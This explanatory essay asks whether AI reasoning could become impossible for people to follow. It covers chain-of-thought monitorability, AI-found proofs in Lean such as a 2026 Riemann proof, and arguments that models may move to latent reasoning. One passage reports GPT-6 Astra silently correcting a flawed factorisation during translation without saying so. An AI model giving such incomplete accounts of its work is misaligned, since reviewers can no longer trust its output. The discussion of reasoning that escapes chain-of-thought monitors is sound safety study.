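# Whether AI systems could reason in ways people cannot follow, and whether they would drop human disciplines and the scientific method

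## How AI models reason, and the two claims about them

Large language models are the computer programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they read and write text. On hard problems, they usually write working notes before answering, mostly in ordinary language that people can read. Two claims about the future of AI reasoning are often made together. The first is that very capable AI systems could reason in ways people cannot follow. The second is that such systems would stop sorting knowledge into physics, biology and the other human disciplines, and would give up the scientific method. To judge either claim, it helps to know what happens inside a model between a question and its answer, and how much of that work appears as text.

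### Tokens, layers and internal states

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. Models split text differently. Meta's Llama 3 treats a number of up to three digits, such as 347, as one token, while Alibaba's Qwen models split it into single digits, according to *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), a study of arithmetic errors.

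Nearly all leading models are transformers, which stack many layers of arithmetic. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called the internal state, and each layer computes new states from those of the layer below. Part of this work uses only a single token's state. Another part, called attention, lets the state at one token draw on the states at earlier tokens, so that the state at "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" stands for. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again to produce the next one.

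Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, describe a forward pass as billions of computations and thousands of internal states that produce a single token. Within the pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from layer 20 can feed layer 21, at the same token or a later one, but it can't feed layer 5. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a standard transformer can send information from later layers back to earlier ones only by writing a token, which it then reads as input.

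### Why writing steps down helps

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to itself while working towards an answer. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares a single forward pass through the model's layers to a snap answer, which can be quite clever but seldom gets through complicated mathematics or programming. With a chain of thought, the model writes an intermediate result on what Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, calls a scratch pad, then runs the text through all its layers again to produce the next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports marked gains in mathematics, coding and science from systems that generate such intermediate steps.

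One mathematical explanation of why this works starts with serial tasks, in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each page of a book gives only the number of the next page to read, a reader has to read the first nine pages in the sequence to find the tenth, and helpers can't speed this up. A model that answers at once can perform only as many dependent steps as its layers allow, and its designers fixed that number when they built it. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T intermediate tokens raises the number of possible serial steps to T, and T can grow with the problem.

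The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain of thought adds little to what the model can solve if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Many serial problems seem to need a number of steps proportional to that length.

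These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right settings, but they don't show that training will find those settings. They also depend on the number of intermediate tokens, not on what the tokens mean, so they hold even if the intermediate text isn't English or isn't readable at all.

### One multiplication, done two ways

Take 347 × 286. A model that writes its steps might produce something like this:

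- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 347 × 80 = 27,760, running total 29,842
- 347 × 200 = 69,400, running total 99,242

Each line is an easy task. By the time the model writes 29,842, both numbers it has to add are already in the text, where it can use attention to retrieve them. A person can check each line and, if the total is wrong, find the line with the mistake. Some of the work still happens in the model's internal states (the text doesn't show how it got 2,082), but the plan and the intermediate results are written out.

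If the model has to answer at once, it must start with the leading 9. Even that digit is hard to estimate, because rounding 347 up to 350 gives 100,100, which has one digit too many. The partial products, or something that does the same job, have to exist in the model's internal states before it writes anything.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for them. They trained a very small transformer, with two layers, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. At first the training examples contained written partial products and running sums, as in the list above. The researchers then deleted tokens from the start of the working, round by round, until only the question and the answer were left. The resulting network got every answer right with no written steps. A network of the same design trained only on questions and answers got under 1% right,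 and one with 12 layers did no better.

The researchers then looked inside the successful network. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products in the internal states at earlier tokens. Its second layer fetched the products it needed for each digit of the answer. The network wrote the answer units digit first, which makes carrying easier. By fitting a simple formula to the internal states, the researchers could also recover the running sum far more accurately than they could from the network that had failed. The working was all in the internal states, where no reader of the output would see it. The researchers also found that an extra training signal, which pushed the network to represent the running sum, was enough for it to learn multiplication from examples with no written working. The two-layer design was therefore capable of the task, but ordinary training had failed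 to find the method.

The evidence is less clear for general-purpose models. Bolton and colleagues asked several small ones to multiply numbers without showing any working. On three-digit by three-digit problems, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%. Across all the problem sizes tested, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Children doing long multiplication don't usually make mistakes like that, and Bolton and colleagues suspect that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports more human-like errors in an older family, Qwen2.5. As those models grow, more of their errors are exact multiples of ten, the kind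 of near miss people make when they multiply on paper. Both findings are indirect evidence, because they infer a model's method from its mistakes, and the results may differ simply because the models tested were different.

For a while, a model's performance could depend heavily on whether it wrote out its reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) includes a multiplication test in which answers must match the first 15 significant digits. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.8% with its reasoning set to the maximum and 14.2% with it set to the minimum. DeepSeek v3.1, a Chinese model, scored 63.6% with written reasoning and 20.2% without it.

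Newer models depend less on written steps, at least when multiplying numbers of moderate size. Baherwani and colleagues gave models ten solved examples and asked for an immediate answer to four-digit by four-digit problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8%, while GPT-5.5 reached 98.5% and the large Qwen3.5-397B reached 99.3%. (The two GPT figures are less certain because the researchers could not fix the opening words of those models' replies, as they did for most of the others.) Models that multiplied well did not always do well on problems with five to seven nested operations, where each result feeds the next. Qwen3.5-397B fell to 18.9%, roughly as the theory of serial steps predicts, but GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to general progress, reporting that models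 that predict text better also reason better without written steps.

### What the two stages of training reward

These models write their working in English because developers train them in stages that reward different things.

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, from the tokens before it. After each prediction, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To predict well, the model has to learn how people set out a proof, an excuse or a long multiplication. Korbak and colleagues say pretraining leaves models with a strong "natural language prior", meaning that when models write notes to themselves, they tend to use words much as people do.

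Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. In the form that matters most for reasoning, they give the model a problem with a checkable answer, let it write many attempts, score the final answers, and adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more probable. Because the score depends only on the final answer, training strengthens any working that helps, whether or not a person could understand it. Korbak and colleagues observe that in earlier practice, people had written or judged nearly all the material that shaped a model. Developers can also grade the working itself, for its length or style, for example. This brings human preferences back in, but it may make the text a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer.

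A student whose examiner looks only at the final answer is in a similar position. The student's rough work will probably still be legible, because that is how the student learned to write, but the exam gives no reason to keep it legible. Experiments are needed to find out how far models' reasoning remains readable as they are trained with more reinforcement learning.

### The two claims and why they are separate

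Put neutrally, the claims are these:

1. **Unreadable reasoning.** Capable AI systems could reason in ways that people cannot follow.
2. **Abandoned disciplines and method.** Such systems would stop dividing knowledge into the human disciplines, and would abandon the scientific method.

A transformer's reasoning could become unreadable in two ways, both of which Korbak and colleagues mention. The model might use its tokens with meanings that people cannot decode, or the reasoning might move out of the text and into the model's internal states, as in designs that run some layers several times before writing each token. Kahn reports that OpenAI uses such a design for part of its Astra model. Following a model's reasoning can mean several things: that a person can read the text (legibility), that the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed (coverage), that the text reflects what produced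 the answer (faithfulness), or that an observer can tell what the system is doing from all the evidence together. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, calls this last sense monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026).

The claim about disciplines and method is worded more strongly, since it is about what AI systems would do, not only what they could do. It also concerns a different subject, which is how a reasoner organizes what it has learned and tests its guesses. Neither depends on whether anyone else can follow its reasoning.

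An AI system could run a laboratory while doing all its thinking in internal states that no one can interpret, and still vary one ingredient at a time, keep a control sample, and drop a hypothesis when the measurements contradict it. Onlookers would see the experiments without understanding the thoughts behind them. Conversely, a system could write plain English throughout but never test anything, or move from enzymes to shipping costs and back within a paragraph with no sign that these belong to different subjects.

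The network that Bai and colleagues analyzed is a very small example of a model using a familiar method with an unfamiliar representation. It wrote no steps, and it represented the ten digits internally as the corners of two stacked pentagons, with the even digits on one and the odd digits on the other. It used this representation to compute the ordinary set of digit-by-digit products.

So the argument that AI systems with unreadable reasoning would abandon disciplines or experiments needs a further premise. One possibility is that people divide knowledge into subjects and run experiments only because human minds are limited and have to explain themselves to one another. This may be partly true of disciplines, since university departments serve human needs such as teaching and specialisation. It seems less plausible for experiments, because any reasoner has to tell cause from coincidence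 to find out whether a drug works, whatever notation it thinks in. A system that didn't separate "chemistry" from "biology" could still test its guesses.

The two claims are linked because whether people can read a system's reasoning affects how they can check its methods. If nobody can read it, observers have to infer the methods from the system's behaviour: which measurements it requests, what it changes between trials, and whether its predictions hold for new cases.

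## What it means for reasoning to be impossible to follow

People call reasoning impossible to follow when it is in code, when a step is missing, when it runs to millions of lines, or when they suspect that no human could understand it. These complaints have different remedies, and people who start by arguing about one often end up arguing about another.

### Legibility, coverage, faithfulness and monitorability

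Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give the most exact definitions of legibility and coverage in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They wanted scores that a developer could easily compute for any model.

Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning in a chain of thought. It is scored from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow, based on a reader with the same language skills as the user who asked the question. An argument in Chinese therefore scores 0 if the question was in English, even if the argument is flawless. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so muddled reasoning can score 4 if the reader can follow it easily.

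Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. The test is whether a person with the user's expertise could get from the text to the answer without adding any non-trivial step. The coverage scale also runs from 0 to 4.

A text can have either property, coverage or legibility, without the other. Suppose a model multiplies 347 by 286 and writes every partial product in a cipher that replaces each digit with an invented symbol. Coverage is complete, because anyone who broke the cipher would find every step, but legibility is zero. If the model instead uses ordinary digits but leaves out the line for 347 × 80, the text is perfectly legible, but the reader has to do that multiplication to arrive at 99,242. Emmons and colleagues altered real chains of thought in both ways to check that their scoring, done by another language model, could tell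 the two apart. Ciphers and invented languages cut the legibility score to half its maximum or less. Removing an important step lowered the coverage score and often left legibility high.

Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer. A model might have memorized the answer to 347 × 286 and still write out three correct partial products that it didn't use. The working would be legible and complete, but a reader who relied on it would be wrong about where the answer came from. Emmons and colleagues don't score faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it. Instead, they score only correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably needed its written steps.

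Monitorability depends on what an observer wants to find out. Emmons and colleagues use the term for whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that a model is taking dangerous actions. The AI Security Institute uses it more broadly, to include evidence from the actions themselves and any other source. In this broader sense, an agent whose notes are gibberish is still monitorable if an observer can see it copying a password file. An agent's notes might also describe a routine clean-up in good English but never mention why it deleted one particular file, which makes them legible but not much help to the observer. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors with access to the chain of thought do better than those that see only actions, though Korbak and colleagues say they still miss some misbehaviour. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since an AI might read a cipher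 that a person can't. Emmons and colleagues therefore treat their human-centred scores as a lower bound.

### Five versions of the claim

Those four properties describe a model's text and what an observer can learn from it. The claim that people could not follow an AI system's reasoning is broader, and it comes in at least five grades:

1. *Unwritten.* The reasoning happens in internal states, so there is no text to read. The small network that multiplied four-digit numbers without writing a step is an example.
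2. *Private notation.* The model writes its steps down, but uses tokens in ways that people can't decode.
3. *Too long to survey.* Any single step is readable, but there are more steps than a person could get through or hold together.
4. *Missing concepts.* The steps rest on ideas that people don't have but could learn, much as a good mathematician of 1600 could have learned calculus.
5. *Beyond human understanding.* No human could follow the reasoning, however long they studied and however good their teacher was.

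To follow unwritten reasoning, people would need a way to read the model's internal states. They would need a decoder for a private notation, a shorter version or more readers for an overlong argument, and a teacher for concepts they lack. Nothing would help them follow reasoning that is beyond human understanding. Several of these obstacles can apply to the same piece of reasoning, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a model's failure to write out its steps is not evidence that a person would be unable to follow them if they were written down.

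The word "people" also needs defining. It could mean one person working alone, a research community with computers, or any human who might ever live. Philosophers argued over these differences after a famous proof in the 1970s.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that none of the arrangements could occur in such a map, a computation far too long for anyone to check by hand.

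Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could check every step. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, yet mathematicians accepted the theorem. Tymoczko concluded that they now accepted something like an experiment as part of a proof, and that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable.

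Tymoczko also told a story about a Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many results in the usual way, earns enormous respect, and then begins to justify new results with the words "Simon says". The other Martians accept these too. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon, and is more reasonable only because we have evidence about how computers work. The story fits an AI system better than the computer of 1976, because that computer ran a program its users had written and understood.

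Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is no part of what makes something a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken changed only the method of checking. Human mathematics already contained arguments that no one person had surveyed, which supports Teller's view. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of journal pages by about a hundred authors, and mathematicians who use it mostly trust one another that it is correct.

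The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced more general terms in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for trusting its result. A process can therefore be opaque to one scientist and clear to another, or stop being opaque when someone explains it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The computer's part of the four-colour proof is essentially opaque to a lone human because no one lives long enough to check every step, though a student could check any single one. Essential opacity therefore doesn't imply that any idea in the process is beyond human understanding.

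### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon have a machine-checked proof of an important theorem that nobody could explain. Such a proof appeared about three months later.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that, apart from a well-understood family, all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, the critical line. This would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalization of it, found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 175,187 files of code totaling about 17 million lines. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer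 can check every inference. Only one of the files contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
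- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

None of this required anyone to know how the argument worked. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

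The Lean code has perfect coverage and very poor legibility, in the terms of Emmons and colleagues. Those terms apply only by analogy, because they describe a chain of thought, which records work in progress, and the code is a finished product. Someone who understood every line would know why the Riemann hypothesis is true but might still have no idea how Claude found the argument. Tao observes that human authors can describe their false starts and insights, while current AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem.

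Within two days, mathematicians had a good outline of the proof and a precise list of what they couldn't yet explain. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into fourteen components and summarizes them in three steps. The first establishes an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. The second uses a standard transform to show that any zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with the bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left of the line. The guide identifies the bound as the hard part, and it is also the part people did not yet understand. By 22 November, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft explanation written with the help of three AI systems. It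 derives the hypothesis from the bound and two other estimates, but it only reduces the bound to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

### How much of the length was necessary

Much of the proof's length was unnecessary and came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it. Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorems never used. Jay reports that this removed at most about 8% and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, more than 99% fewer than the original. Another, with about 300,000 lines, includes documentation for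 human readers. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

Estimates of the length in ordinary pages are shakier. Alpöge announced that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge called that figure a joke a few days later, and that the real one was about 60,000. Jay used the larger figure to estimate that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages. The same calculation with the smaller figure gives a little over 300, which is probably too low, since compact code packs more mathematics into each line and Rubinstein's unfinished draft is already 265 pages long. Even 1,300 pages would be within the range of long human proofs.

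So it was premature to call this proof too long for people to survey, though for five days it looked like the clearest example anyone had produced. The rewrite doesn't show that every long proof can be shortened in the same way, and some provably can't. If there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by searching all the proofs up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. So no such limit exists, and in any such system some short theorems have only absurdly long proofs. This doesn't show whether any theorem that people care about is one of them, and the Riemann hypothesis evidently isn't.

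The proof seems to rely heavily on mathematics that people developed. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on the day of the release that the argument seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities do expect the proof to contain new ideas, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, thinks distilling them will take years. But the obstacles people have described so far are the proof's length, its poor organization and the breadth of background a reader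 needs. Nobody has yet identified a concept in the proof that mathematicians tried to learn and couldn't.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

People understand some AI-assisted results much better than others, and the Riemann proof is the least understood. Tao ranked three results that appeared on the same day by how "digested" they were, and he put it last. He put first a human-readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe an idealized fluid without friction, can produce infinite speeds in finite time. The second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its general strategy was clear, but the paper still needed professional writing. AI authorship alone doesn't make a proof opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI system had proved this weaker relative of the Riemann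 hypothesis a month earlier, and that human experts had unpacked the proof.

A conversation can sometimes convey the main ideas of a proof produced with AI. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs, with significant input from AI, that solutions to several fluid equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster explained the main ideas over the phone to Tao, who then set out the strategy in a short post (Tao 2026). The construction adds small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow, lets the slower parts of the flow amplify them until the waves dominate, and repeats. Tao described the call as a refreshing change from communicating through AI.

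OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes result, announced that same month, shows a different gap between checking and understanding. The company published a paper and a Lean proof, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that their arguments differ. At one point OpenAI's paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the Lean proof needs five because it relies on a different series. Elsewhere the two bound the same quantity with different formulas and arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, only that the Lean proof establishes the theorem without checking the paper's explanation.

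They illustrate this with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the factored form equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code passed. Someone who read the bad proof and thought Lean had verified it would believe a true result because of a wrong argument.

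A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that about eight hours later Vakil added that several readers, helped by AI models, had reported problems in it. For a few days, mathematicians had this apparently flawed proof alongside the one in the code Alpöge had released, which was certainly correct but which nobody could explain.

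In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede describe this as a split between two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid inferences that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. With AI systems, that is no longer true, and De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that readers of a proof traditionally don't have to rely on testimony, since in principle anyone can check it alone.

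Whether to withhold the word "solution" is partly a matter of taste, since the theorems are proved and other mathematicians can build on them. But the complaint about understanding has real consequences. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that the value of the Navier–Stokes problem lay largely in the further advances that work on it might inspire. A solution would have little direct use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can do. A mostly AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao also warns against the obvious remedy of having an AI system write a smooth exposition. A human author's apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas show readers where the hard parts are, and too much polish removes these signs, leaving a text that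 is easy to read but poor at producing understanding.

Checking can also fall behind. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Torres reports that, according to Buzzard, many of them had still not gone through the tools that confirm a Lean proof establishes the intended theorem by 12 November.

### Could some reasoning be beyond any human?

A proof that nobody understands yet is very different from one that nobody could ever understand. The arguments that the second kind could exist come mainly from philosophy, and most of them are older than modern AI.

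Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) introduced the term cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn argues that minds are biological products and, like other organs, have strengths and limits. No amount of training will give a monkey the concept of an electron, and it would be surprising if human minds, which also evolved, had no such limits. Closure is a limit of the mind, so what a mind cannot grasp may still be real and quite ordinary. McGinn thought the link between brain and consciousness was one such thing for humans.

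The argument makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but it doesn't identify any. The inference from monkeys to humans is also open to challenge, because humans have used language, writing and mathematics to form concepts they did not evolve to understand.

Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) has a comparison that avoids this objection. Imagine people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They talk, argue and learn, but they can't understand general relativity. If the rest of us didn't exist, a philosopher among them might say that it makes no sense to speak of truths nobody could conceive. That philosopher would be wrong, and Nagel sees no reason to think that ordinary adults are in a better position. These people have a language and still can't understand relativity, so language alone may not be enough to understand everything. But the example stipulates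 minds that can't develop further, and whether adult humans as a group are like that is the point in dispute.

Donald Davidson attacked the idea from another side in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson's target was the notion of a language so alien that none of it could be translated into ours. The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. To count some activity as speech, an observer needs evidence that the speaker means something by it.
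2. An observer can get this evidence only by working out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together, which requires assuming that the speaker is right about most ordinary things.
3. An observer who has done that already has a rough translation.
4. So no evidence could show that something was a language and also that it was wholly untranslatable.

Davidson added that we cannot understand what it means for a sentence to be true apart from translating it into a language we know, so "true but untranslatable" is meaningless too. Translation can still partly fail, but only against a background of shared beliefs.

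Nagel replies that this confuses what exists with what we could recognize. A philosopher among the nine-year-olds could use Davidson's argument word for word and reach a false conclusion. AI systems raise a further difficulty, because researchers can tell that a string of tokens contributes to a model's answer without translating it. They can delete the tokens and see whether the model's accuracy collapses. Davidson could answer that the tokens are then part of a mechanism, like the beads of an abacus, and have no meaning to translate. That may save the thesis about language, but people could still be unable to follow the mechanism, and the claim about AI reasoning requires only that.

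The most optimistic argument is David Deutsch's in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, calls humans "universal explainers":

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Human brains, with aids such as paper, are universal in this sense.
3. Understanding an explanation is a kind of computation.
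4. So whatever an alien or an AI system can understand, a human can understand too, and the only possible differences are in speed and memory, which technology can supply.

Deutsch adds that a world with regions forever closed to human explanation would be no better than a world with magic in it.

The usual objection to the words "given enough time and memory" is that a person has limited amounts of both. A single forward pass of a large model takes billions of arithmetic operations. At one operation a second, a person would need almost 32 years for the first billion, and so might spend a working life on one token. Even then, the person would have no idea why the model produced that token. John Searle made a similar point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese. Universality guarantees only that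 a human can imitate any computation, but the argument requires that the human also understand it.

Deutsch can reply that understanding means having the explanation, which is usually far shorter than the computation, as the shrinking Riemann proof illustrates. But some successful reasoning may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow in a lifetime. And if a machine has to supply most of the memory and speed, it is doubtful whether the human is the one who understands. Deutsch's argument counts against the view that human thought has a sharp limit that no notation or tool could overcome, but it is much weaker against limits that come from finite working memory and a lifespan of some eighty years.

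Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* how humans could give sensible instructions to an AI system that surpasses them roughly as much as they surpass ants. Nobody can give direct examples of options that humans could never think of, so Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants.

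In one memoir, the humans are only allowed to pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. In another, the humans take satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they breed them in vast farms to kill more. The ants couldn't have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. In the last, a council debates what the ants would want if they understood relativity, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer.

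These stories describe a situation vividly but don't show that it will arise. Conitzer grants that the analogy fails in places, since ants never built humans and both are products of evolution. Ants also have no language in which to learn anything new, which makes them a worse comparison than Nagel's nine-year-olds. Conitzer is unsure how anyone could be confident that everything significant is within human reach, and mentions quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive interpretation after a century. That example is doubtful, because physicists teach the theory to undergraduates and use it to design electronics. They lack a satisfying picture of what the theory describes, which is a real gap in understanding but a much smaller one than an ant's ignorance of fungi.

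### Which versions evidence can test

Researchers can test for unwritten reasoning by checking whether a model still solves a problem when it can't write out its steps. They can test for private notation by rewording the chain of thought. If the words carry their ordinary meaning, a careful paraphrase should have little effect on accuracy. A sharp drop would suggest that the model was using the words in some other way.

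Claims that reasoning is too long to follow can also be tested, but they need to specify a reader and a date, as in Humphreys's definition. For example, "No mathematician can survey the Riemann proof" was a reasonable claim on 21 November but much more likely to be wrong by 26 November.

Testing whether people lack a concept requires trying to teach it to them. Researchers have done this with chess grandmasters, using concepts from a chess program. If people do better on new problems after the teaching, they lacked the concept and were able to learn it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor or the time too short.

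For the same reason, no experiment can establish that a piece of reasoning is beyond all human understanding. One person who understood it would refute the claim, but any number of failures would be equally consistent with nobody having found the right explanation yet. Repeated failure with better and better teachers would suggest that the claim is true, and could justify planning for the worst. Philosophical arguments don't establish the claim either. McGinn and Nagel make it plausible that some truths are beyond human understanding, but extending their arguments to AI would also require showing that systems trained largely on human writing form concepts humans can't grasp, and that they need those concepts for what they do.

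## Why AI systems might stop reasoning in readable language

Today's models write most of their long reasoning in words that people can read, but they may not always do so. The usual argument that they will stop has four premises:

1. Text is a narrow channel, because a model's internal states can hold far more information than the tokens it writes.
2. Training rewards right answers and not readable working, so the language that models use may drift away from ordinary English.
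3. Developers already have workable designs that reason in internal states instead of text.
4. Competition will push developers to adopt those designs.

The language a model reasons in could drift into a private notation, which people might still decode. Developers could also change the design so that the model carries out steps in its internal states and never writes them down, which is called latent reasoning. Either change could happen without the other.

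### How much a token can carry

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens that is about 17.6 bits, and less whenever some tokens are likelier than others. An internal state made of 8,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 128,000 bits, about 7,300 times as much. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, makes a similar comparison, which *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes: a token holds about as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the state. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for long chains of reasoning in internal states.)

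The software keeps only one token at each step, so a model with two possible approaches to a problem has to write down one of them or use more tokens to describe both. This limit is only partial, because attention still lets later tokens draw on the internal states at earlier ones. Only work that has to go back to the early layers must pass through a token.

A reasoning step may also use much less information than the model's state can hold. In the multiplication of 347 by 286, the step after 29,842 needs that running total and little else. There are 100,000 whole numbers of up to five digits, so the total takes fewer than 17 bits, and a model that groups digits in threes can write it in two tokens. The step may not use the other hundred thousand or so bits in the state.

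Discrete tokens also stop errors from building up. Suppose a model passes a number from step to step in its internal states, and each step inflates it by 1%. After 100 steps, the number is about 2.7 times its correct value. If the model writes the number down instead, small errors in the state disappear each time the software picks a token, provided it picks the right one. A written 29,842 is still exactly 29,842 a thousand tokens later. A wrong digit also persists, but the model can reread the text and catch it. If models that reasoned without text had to learn a similar way to round off their internal states, they would gain less from giving up text.

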